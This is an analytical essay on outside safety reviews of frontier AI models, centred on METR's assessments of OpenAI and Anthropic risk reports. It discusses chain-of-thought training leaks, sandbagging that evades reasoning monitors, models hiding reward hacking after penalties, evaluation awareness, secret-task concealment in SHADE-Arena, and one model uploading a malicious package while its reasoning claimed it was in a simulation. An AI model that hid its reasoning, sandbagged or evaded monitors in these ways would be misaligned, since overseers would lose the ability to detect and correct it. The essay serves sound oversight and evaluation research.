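A "yes" means different things for different items. The first item is about what the developer did to the model, which somebody at the company should be able to look up. Several others cover only what the developer knows. The developer could honestly answer "yes" to the sixth even if nobody had looked for a problem. The fifth is better designed, because the developer has to confirm that a search took place and that it found nothing.

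METR tried to make false or careless answers harder to give. It asked for Anthropic's employees to be able to see the answers, so that anyone who knew better could object, and it got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By publication it had done one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies, and Anthropic had revised one answer after METR asked for details. One interview is not much of a check, but in the GPT-5 card OpenAI mentions no interviews at all, and no training records that METR could compare with the answers.

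METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max again presented METR's key assumptions alongside OpenAI's assertions. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received updated answers to a long-running questionnaire, the model's raw reasoning, and a version of the model with refusals removed.

No checklist could have fixed the timing of the GPT-5 evaluation. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed. The dangers it was studying can arise when a company uses a model internally or when someone steals the weights, and both could happen before the release that the tests were meant to inform.

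### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cyberattacks, the level above "High". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again divides the outside work by subject. The table covers tests of the model's abilities and behaviour.

| Subject | Outside tester | Access and time | What it could not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | SecureBio | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, plus two with safeguards | Whether the model's best answer to one dangerous task would work in practice |
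| Cyberattacks | Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Isolated tests without public internet access | None stated |
| Deception | Apollo Research | Three days, two of them with visible reasoning | Whether low rates of misbehaviour say much about the model's aims |
| Staying within bounds | AISI | Simulated settings | How far the model's suspicion of a simulation affected what it did |
| Ease of monitoring | AISI | Limited time; tests of longer, independent tasks not completed | Whether the model evades monitors in practice |
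| Hidden instructions in web pages and files | Gray Swan | 1,810 selected attacks | None stated |
| Self-improvement | None named | None | Not applicable |

OpenAI now reports far more of what the testers could not establish. In one test, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of baseline runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also showed signs of recognising a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and Apollo said that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence either way.

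OpenAI reached a more worrying conclusion about cyberattacks than its outside tester did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* warned of meaningful risk to real systems but reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI based its conclusion on this stronger evidence. A narrow outside test can make a model look safer than it is, as OpenAI's own testing revealed in this case.

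The self-improvement row has moved the other way. OpenAI placed Astra below High based on its own tests, including one in which the model fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from the company's research. The contents list of the GPT-5.5 card shows only internal tests under the same heading, so the lack of outside testing predates Astra. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which came between the two. The next report listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* is on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though METR also lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October 2026 and may have examined some of the same questions.

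METR's argument about GPT-5 would be much harder to make for Astra. It relied on the model's written reasoning to reveal sandbagging, and OpenAI found that Astra can keep sandbagging out of its reasoning when told to. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. These results don't show that Astra held back in the self-improvement tests, because OpenAI had instructed the model to deceive, and AISI found no sign of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. OpenAI also says it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct training pressure acted on the reasoning. METR had asked it to confirm something close to this a year earlier, but the card for Astra doesn't name any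 outside evaluator who asked.

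## The assumption that a model's reasoning was not trained to look good

OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning, and METR had no way to verify this. Later that summer, METR asked Anthropic the same question about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave a reassuring answer, then had to correct it when METR asked for details. Over the following year, Anthropic found more cases in which it had accidentally applied training pressure to a model's written reasoning, and Google reported one of its own.

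### How training can spoil the evidence

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes find shortcuts that score highly without doing the task, such as code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model that plans a shortcut often writes about it in its reasoning, where a monitor can catch it.

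If the grader also reads the reasoning and penalizes any mention of a shortcut, the model can raise its score either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a little of this pressure produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but too much taught them to hide their intent while still cheating at a significant rate. Because it is hard to tell when a model has started hiding its intent, the paper suggests that developers may have to avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning at all, even if the model performs somewhat worse as a result.

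In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called reading models' reasoning a promising safety method but an imperfect and possibly fragile one. One reason for the fragility is that developers can unintentionally reward reasoning that looks good, just by giving a grader the whole transcript instead of only the final answer.

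Many safety arguments assume that the model's reasoning was not trained to look good. METR's argument that GPT-5 had not underperformed on purpose was one of them. A developer may also say that a model has no hidden aims, because none appeared in thousands of pages of reasoning, and that monitoring would detect any that emerged. These arguments are not independent, because training that taught the model to keep its intentions out of its reasoning would weaken all of them.

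### Anthropic's pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic (2025) published a risk report on Opus 4. It dealt with "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe it as practice for the argument that Anthropic's safety framework would require for more capable models. The framework did not yet require one for Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, and rested this on three general claims:

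1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then applied these claims to nine ways sabotage might happen, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models.

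The first claim depends little on the model's written reasoning, since a model's mistakes show up in its work. The second relies on that reasoning a good deal. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic gave Opus 4 a harmless task along with a harmful one to complete in secret. With its reasoning switched on, the model could not avoid mentioning the secret task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic's two other tests of the second claim also monitored the reasoning in some form. For the third claim, the finding that Opus 4 showed no significant sandbagging came mainly from reading its reasoning in dangerous-capability tests. The reasoning also mattered for several of the nine pathways. For example, Anthropic expected that a model sabotaging a safety experiment would probably write something malicious in the process, and that monitors could detect it.

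Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4's reasoning often left out information that had influenced the model's behaviour, and it also drew on human testing, code review and experience with earlier models. If the reasoning proved untrustworthy, several parts of the argument would be weaker, but each would still have some other support.

### The answer that changed

Anthropic gave METR a draft of its report on 20 August 2025, including the passages it planned to redact. METR sent back its assurance checklist, and Anthropic replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. METR asked how much. Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

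According to the published version of the pilot report, training did apply some pressure that probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic blamed "internal miscommunications" that became clear only through METR's questions. It had no strict policy against such pressure, though it had moved away from it for its newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Two teams at Anthropic might therefore have given different answers about whether the reasoning was exempt from this pressure. The checklist alone had not revealed the problem, and a reviewer who accepted the first reply would have assessed an argument with a false premise.

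The correction gave METR more reason to doubt parts of the argument but did not overturn the conclusion. METR accepted the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection concerned what it called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive Opus 4 would have needed to work out a concealment strategy without writing any of it down, which seemed beyond the model. METR replied that the model might not need a strategy, because training could make concealment a habit. It thought Opus 4 might also recognise some tests without deliberate reasoning, which would make the alignment tests behind the third claim less informative than Anthropic supposed.

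Anthropic did check for concealment. It compared how often its classifiers flagged reward hacking in the reasoning and code comments alone with how often they flagged it in full transcripts. If the model were learning to cheat silently, the first rate should have fallen faster than the second, but the two moved together. METR was not persuaded, because it saw no clear reason to expect that learning to hide cheating would make the first rate fall faster. Both rates also include only the cheating that the classifiers caught.

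METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low, citing the model's limited abilities and METR's own experience with earlier models. By a strict definition, the assumption about training pressure was therefore not load-bearing for Opus 4, because the conclusion held even though the assumption failed. But Anthropic expected that models might fairly soon be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment tests. A safety case for such a model could not rely on limited abilities and would have to rely more on the model's reasoning or on other evidence.

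### What METR could not verify

The limits that METR listed also affect that fallback. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", meaning how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, adjusted for better training methods. METR considered this information especially important to its view of what Opus 4 could do, because a modest increase makes a sudden jump in ability unlikely. METR also had its own measurements of the model's time horizon, but the evidence that made the false assumption tolerable still came partly from Anthropic, which had made that assumption.

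METR's one interview with an employee could do little about this. METR compared Anthropic's answers with what the employee believed, so it could catch a misleading answer much more easily than a mistake the employee shared. METR could not publish the checklist answers, so outsiders cannot judge how much pressure Anthropic had found. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, but it made no changes.

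Anthropic gave METR some evidence of how accurate Anthropic's monitors were. METR considered testing the monitors itself on a collection of examples of model misbehaviour, but dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers because the examples did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on real incidents that people had identified.

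### More leaks in 2026

After the pilot, Anthropic knew about the problem and had changed its practice, but Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two further errors. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed some of the model's reasoning to the grader. The error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a separate error that affected about 8% of episodes (single attempts at a task) in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. This second error had also occurred, unnoticed, in the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

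Section 5.2.3 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave new estimates, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The right-hand column below follows from these estimates by simple arithmetic.

| Model | Share of training episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 random episodes include an exposed one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
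| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% in April, perhaps because the August estimate counts only episodes that Anthropic later trained on. The figure for Opus 4.6 is at least twenty times the one in its system card. thezvi calls all of these numbers lower bounds, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to the brokerage site Webull, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

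The damage from the leaks is harder to estimate, because the percentages measure how often the grader saw the reasoning, not how much the reasoning affected its scores. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* notes that in April Anthropic was unsure of the effect but acknowledged that the leaks might have improved the model's ability to reason opaquely and keep secrets. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the leaks had substantially reduced how well a monitor could catch Mythos Preview by reading its reasoning. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, the same test in which Opus 4 had been unable to conceal its secret task. Anthropic saw no sign that the reasoning had become a less faithful account of how the model reached its answers.

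Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's largely because they don't sharply separate reasoning from output, and it doubts that the accidents are the main problem. Training the output to look good would then make the reasoning look better too, even without a leak. If that is right, Anthropic could fix every faulty grader and its models' reasoning would still look better than it should. Redwood also warns that a later model may inherit the problem if its developer begins its training with an affected model's reasoning.

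A later incident shows how far a model's reasoning can differ from its behaviour. While uploading a malicious software package to a public repository, Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found its actions consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet. The leaks may have had nothing to do with this, but someone who read only the reasoning would have been misled.

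### Which reports relied on it

The pilot report on Opus 4 is the clearest case of a reviewed argument that used the assumption, and Anthropic corrected it before publication. The reports that followed in early 2026 are less clear cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, supported its alignment assessment partly by claiming that there had been little significant contamination, which roughly means that training had not interfered with what the assessment measured. Anthropic also promised some outside reviewers access to the redacted passages of its separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anyone who reviewed that report before April could have known about the tiny error in the system card, but the larger one had not yet come to light.

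Redwood Research is critical of Anthropic's processes, but says that by the time of the Mythos Preview disclosure the company did not rely much on readable reasoning in its risk report, and so had not made protecting that readability a top priority. Anthropic said in its risk update on Mythos Preview that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes posed no significant danger at the model's level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

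The August report seems to rely on the reasoning more than this would suggest. Its first claim was that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the evidence included their difficulty in keeping things out of their written reasoning. As thezvi points out, Anthropic conceded that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. In Anthropic's defence, it measured these abilities after training, so the results should already reflect any effect of the leaks. Redwood's view also helps Anthropic somewhat. It thinks that pressure on the reasoning mainly changes whether a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to write down, and does little to help it carry out complicated plans without written reasoning. Monitors would then still have a good chance of seeing an elaborate plot, but would probably miss a simple act of bad faith. METR had made much the same distinction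 in its objection to the pilot report.

### A penalty at Google

Anthropic had no clean comparison between a model trained with the leak and one trained without it. Google came closer to having one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. The paper uses this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

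Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone monitoring the reasoning alone would have concluded that the penalty was working. But features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

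These numbers are worse in combination than separately. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. The number that a monitor could read about in the reasoning fell only from 89 to 80.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the silence. But the run was small and did not produce a production model. Its result does not carry over directly to Mythos Preview, where the exposure affected a minority of episodes and Anthropic had not set out to penalise talk of shortcuts. It does show that the first sign of this mistake can be an apparent improvement.

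### Who could have looked

The only way to be sure whether a grader saw the reasoning is to examine what the grader received. Access to the finished model is not enough, because the model's reasoning does not show what training rewarded. In 2025 METR also had an unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and conversations with staff, but it lists no grader inputs or training records among them. Anthropic's own engineers were best placed to check, but Redwood guesses that none of them had the job. Many teams build training tasks in parallel, and any of them can mistakenly let a grader see the reasoning. Apparently nobody was responsible for making sure that all of them had avoided this, even while Anthropic was attesting to the assumption outside the company.

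Redwood Research thinks the checks would have taken little work, though it calls its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic speculation. Someone could have read the exact input to the grader for 100 random episodes. Because the grader saw the reasoning in 8% of episodes, that person would almost certainly have found an example, provided they knew the reasoning was not supposed to be in the input. Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a process for catching faulty tasks before they were used in training.

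Reading samples works poorly for small leaks. At the 0.2% that Anthropic now estimates for Opus 4.6, 100 random episodes would probably contain no example, and at the new target of 0.1%, an inspector would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Redwood's other suggestion, which suits small leaks better, is to have a program change only the reasoning in a finished episode and run the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's ordinary random variation, the grader is seeing reasoning it should not see. A developer could run this test automatically on every training task.

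An outside reviewer could take part in either check without holding the model's weights. The reviewer would need to choose the sample, see the grader's inputs or watch the developer run the altered episodes, and confirm that the sample covered every kind of task and the last stages of training. Graders and training tasks are commercially sensitive, but METR had already worked with sensitive material under a nondisclosure agreement. Someone would also have to request the review, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had not used its power to request one of the August report, according to thezvi. The reviewer would need access during training, because a check at release can find a leak only after the model has learned from it.

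## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, reviewed one section at a time

Anthropic's risk reports each cover several kinds of catastrophe, but the four reviews METR published in 2026 each cover only a single section or a single model. For one review, METR had only the text of a report, while for another its staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. In March and May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly for reasons Anthropic had not given.

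### What the reports cover

In February 2026 Anthropic published two overlapping documents. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* deals with one danger from one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The other, called simply a Risk Report, was the first under version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic intended it to assess the company's activities as a whole, including models that it runs only internally. It has a section on each of four dangers:

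- Sabotage by a model. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible".
- Automated research and development (R&D), where AI speeds up a technical field so much that it upsets the balance of power or helps a model with dangerous goals. Anthropic rated this "very low".
- Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, made by individuals or small groups. The rating was again "very low but not negligible".
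- Novel chemical and biological weapons, made by groups with more money and expertise. Anthropic rated this risk low, with substantial uncertainty.

The August report is 186 pages long, according to thezvi. Anthropic combined the two weapons sections and renamed the sabotage section "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic also raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

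| Part | METR's review | Material METR had |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 12 March | The unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| February: sabotage | None of its own | Not applicable |
| February: automated R&D | 8 May | The report and non-public material, some of it from an earlier review |
| February: known chemical and biological weapons | None | Not applicable |
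| February: novel chemical and biological weapons | None | Not applicable |
| February: overall risk and benefit | None | Not applicable |
| August: misalignment | 20 October | The internal version of the report only |
| August: automated R&D | 5 November | The private version of the report, internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| August: chemical and biological weapons | None | Not applicable |
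| August: overall conclusion | None | Not applicable |

The missing review of the February sabotage section matters little, because Anthropic used the same main claims and the same eight routes to sabotage there as in the separate report. The other gaps are larger. METR's *Updates* page lists no review of the chemical and biological weapons sections or of either report's overall conclusion. Another organisation may have reviewed them, but METR's agreement with Anthropic does not extend to them. The two weapons sections take up 24 pages of the February report, compared with five for the section METR reviewed in May.

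Outsiders tested some of the weapons safeguards through Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for finding ways past its filters. The bounty tests how well the filters work, but not whether they run on all traffic. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had found traffic on which the filters were not running and had downgraded its own February verdict.

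In February, Anthropic gave four dangers low risk ratings and concluded from them that its continued development and release of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Even if every rating is correct, the conclusion follows only if the four dangers include the catastrophes that matter most and the benefits are as large as Anthropic thinks.

The sections also depend on one another. Anthropic's example of serious sabotage is a model that makes a catastrophe of the kind described in the R&D section 50% more likely. If Anthropic had underestimated that catastrophe by half, it would also have underestimated the harm from sabotage by half. METR reviewed the two arguments separately, two months apart.

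### Whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals

Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 had four general claims:

1. Anthropic's training practices are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
2. Anthropic's alignment assessment, which included simulated scenarios and monitoring of real use, found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.
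4. Opus 4.6 is limited in its ability to reason without writing its thoughts down and to carry out long plans, so it would find ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

In its second review of the sabotage report, METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with three of these claims, but marked Claim 3 "Uncertain". That uncertainty also weakens Claim 2. METR agreed that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals and found none, but this result is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them.

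METR's main worry was evaluation awareness, the model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic had tried to limit the problem by generating new test scenarios for each run, but METR expected models to recognise these as artificial too. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which made it more plausible that it had missed something worse. Anthropic had not said how often a model would need to misbehave before the company treated the misbehaviour as a sign of dangerous goals.

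Anthropic reported that on SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a secret task when told to try. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed problems.

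METR could still accept the conclusion because Claims 1 and 4 do not depend on Claim 3. A model that hides its goals is less dangerous if it can't carry out a complicated plan. But the conclusion then depends more on the evidence for what the model could not do, and METR's other major objection was to that evidence.

### The staff survey

Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself was a survey of 16 of its own employees. In the final count, none thought the model had reached the level Anthropic asked about, roughly that of a replacement for a junior researcher. Five had changed their answers before then.

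A count of zero out of 16 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is compatible with about one in six (17%) of the staff who knew the model well thinking it had reached the level. If that were the true share and the 16 were a random sample of those staff, the chance that none of the 16 would say so would be (1 − 0.17)^16, or about 5%. If all five of the changed answers were originally "yes", the first count was five out of 16, or 31%.

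People may have good reasons to change an answer, such as having misread the question. But a question that confused five of 16 people may also have confused some who answered "no". Unless Anthropic went back to everyone, the corrections could only have lowered the count.

Even a larger and more careful survey would have measured employees' opinions, and METR did not think asking employees would reliably catch a worrying new ability as it emerged. It wanted Anthropic to predict which long tasks the model could and could not complete, so that someone could prove the prediction wrong. It also wanted stronger tests of concealment, because Anthropic had measured how well the model could conceal things without first training it to do so as well as possible.

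In May, METR looked more closely at the same survey, which was the main support for the February report's section on automated R&D. METR criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". If the missing response was to the main question, the result was zero out of 15, and the 17% becomes 18%. The difference is small, but the survey covered only 16 people and the error was not noticed until an outside reviewer checked it.

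### Other developers' use of Claude

In its sabotage report, Anthropic listed the claims that would have to remain true for the assessment to cover its next few models. METR thought the list should also have included the claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale in a way that gives the model more opportunity for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. One of the eight routes in the report is sabotage of research at other well-funded AI developers. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 added little risk through this route, but thought the argument for that conclusion would be substantially weaker if the missing claim were false.

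The February Risk Report already gave reason to doubt the missing claim. In it, Anthropic expected major technology companies, "including, in some cases, other frontier AI developers", to make substantial use of Opus 4.6, and acknowledged that it knew less about their use of the model than about its own. The claim could still be true, since another developer could use Claude heavily and supervise it well.

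Anthropic can see how much a customer uses the model, but it is badly placed to find out which systems the model can change and who reviews its work, which the customer knows. METR's evidence came from Anthropic, published research and METR's own tests, so METR could notice that the claim was missing but could not tell whether it was true. Checking it would require the cooperation of Anthropic's competitors, and there is no sign that anyone had the job of asking for it.

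### What Anthropic changed after METR's comments

METR reviewed the sabotage report twice because Anthropic revised it. The first review covers the public version of 11 February, and the second covers a version Anthropic sent on 3 March.

In the February version, Anthropic's argument for Claim 1 assumed that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning. The first edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* objected that they could also come from pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, or from fine-tuning on examples. METR called the exclusion of these possibilities an implicit claim because Anthropic had never stated it. The second review dropped the objection and changed the verdict on Claim 1 from "Mostly agree" to "Agree". The process worked about as well as it can here, since METR found an unstated assumption and Anthropic responded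 within three weeks.

METR withdrew or softened other objections because of things Anthropic told it privately. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for signs that they rewarded power-seeking. The scan had failed on 4% of them, and Anthropic had given those a basic human check. METR found this explanation substantially reassuring, but Anthropic left it out of the report, so readers have to take METR's word that the problem is minor.

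METR reviewed the revised text before it was public. METR (2026) stated its assumption that Anthropic would bring the public version into line with that text, and promised another review if any differences affected its opinions. The revision did not resolve METR's two major objections, which were about the alignment assessment and the limits on the model's abilities.

### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument for it

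METR was harsher in May about the section on automated R&D. It did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took account of the changes Anthropic planned to make and repeated that the support was inadequate. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, because of new evidence since the release of Opus 4.6. METR had evaluated the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field.

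METR was right to answer separately whether the risk was very low and whether Anthropic had shown that it was. Rejecting a conclusion it believed, only because Anthropic had argued for it badly, would have misled readers. METR also recommended that people read its original review, which describes the section as Anthropic first wrote it.

This distinction is easily lost when people repeat the result. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" is true, but it sounds as if METR also approved the argument. Companies can also overstate the scope of a check without meaning to. Three days after publishing the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to say that red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

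Evidence gathered after a release also can't justify the decision to release. In March, METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model. If the model had been dangerous, people might have found out during those weeks of use.

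A few weeks without a visible incident are also weak evidence that rare problems are absent. If a fault caused a visible incident once a week on average, the chance of seeing none in five weeks would be below 1%. If it caused one every six months, the chance would be about 83%. Some forms of sabotage might cause no incident for a long time. Two of the eight routes in Anthropic's report are hidden weaknesses in code and corrupted training data, both meant to help or influence later models. Their effects would be unlikely to appear while Opus 4.6 is the newest model.

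Someone also has to keep such evidence up to date. A developer that cites a test in its safety case has at least some reason to notice when the test becomes outdated. In May, the conclusion rested partly on METR's evaluations and the absence of certain news reports, neither of which Anthropic had included in its argument. Anthropic could fix this by adding the evidence to the next version and assigning someone to monitor it. METR recommended something close to the first step when it asked Anthropic to report other sources of evidence, especially ones that would give earlier warning of AI progress.

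### Whether later models can inherit the verdict

METR's agreement in May covered automated R&D by Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". It did not cover Mythos Preview, a more capable model for which Anthropic had published a separate risk update a month earlier.

Reassurance from one model's public use is especially hard to apply to the next, because every new model starts with no record of public use and some are never released. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal model called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its Mythos models, according to Axios. Model 2 therefore had no public use to cite as evidence of safety, although Anthropic's employees could still observe it at work.

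A developer can argue instead that its new model closely resembles the old one. Anthropic considered a dramatic shift in alignment from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 unlikely, given the size of the changes it had made to the model's scale and training. METR, which had private information about those changes, thought they were plausibly large enough that the good behaviour of Opus 4.5 gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. In its first review, METR had asked for experiments showing that changes of a similar size had left a model's alignment intact. If this argument is doubtful for the single step from 4.5 to 4.6, it is more doubtful for a series of such steps.

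Measurements from earlier reviews carry over to later ones better than verdicts do, provided someone adds new measurements. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it used its findings on earlier models as background. It also had the new model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR could then check whether the new model fitted the established trend. It called the assessment preliminary, and most of the new information came from Anthropic, so a mistake in the company's figures could also have carried over into METR's assessment.

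### The report alone in October, the data in November

METR's access varied greatly across its reviews of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had agreed to do this review before Anthropic announced better access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions.

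Someone with only the report can check whether its argument holds together, for example whether Anthropic's eight numbered claims in the misalignment section are enough to establish low risk. It is harder to check a claim such as 3.3, that the training processes for these particular models were somewhat unlikely to have produced severe hidden misalignment. A reader can judge whether Anthropic's description of the training supports the claim, but not whether the description is accurate, as METR had learned from the pilot report on Opus 4.

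The November review came out of a much larger investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on that investigation from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw Anthropic's internal data on training, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

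METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both can be true, because a company sets an early warning threshold so that it can act before the danger arrives. But crossing it would change what Anthropic ought to do next, and a reader who looked only at the risk rating would miss that.

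The two versions of Anthropic's report also differed on a closely related point, how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the speed-up at less than double, while the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate, but a reviewer with only the public version could not have known how close that estimate was to 2.

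METR's own estimate for October is also uncertain. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A combined benchmark score gave 1.9 times, which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

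Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. Based on her reading of her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy, she thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

Other people can't easily settle the disagreement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted evidence. But it said that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted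 in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that other experts might interpret differently, which is still much better than having only Anthropic's word. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting to get the investigation, and he wanted Congress to obtain the full version.

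### Is the list of threats complete?

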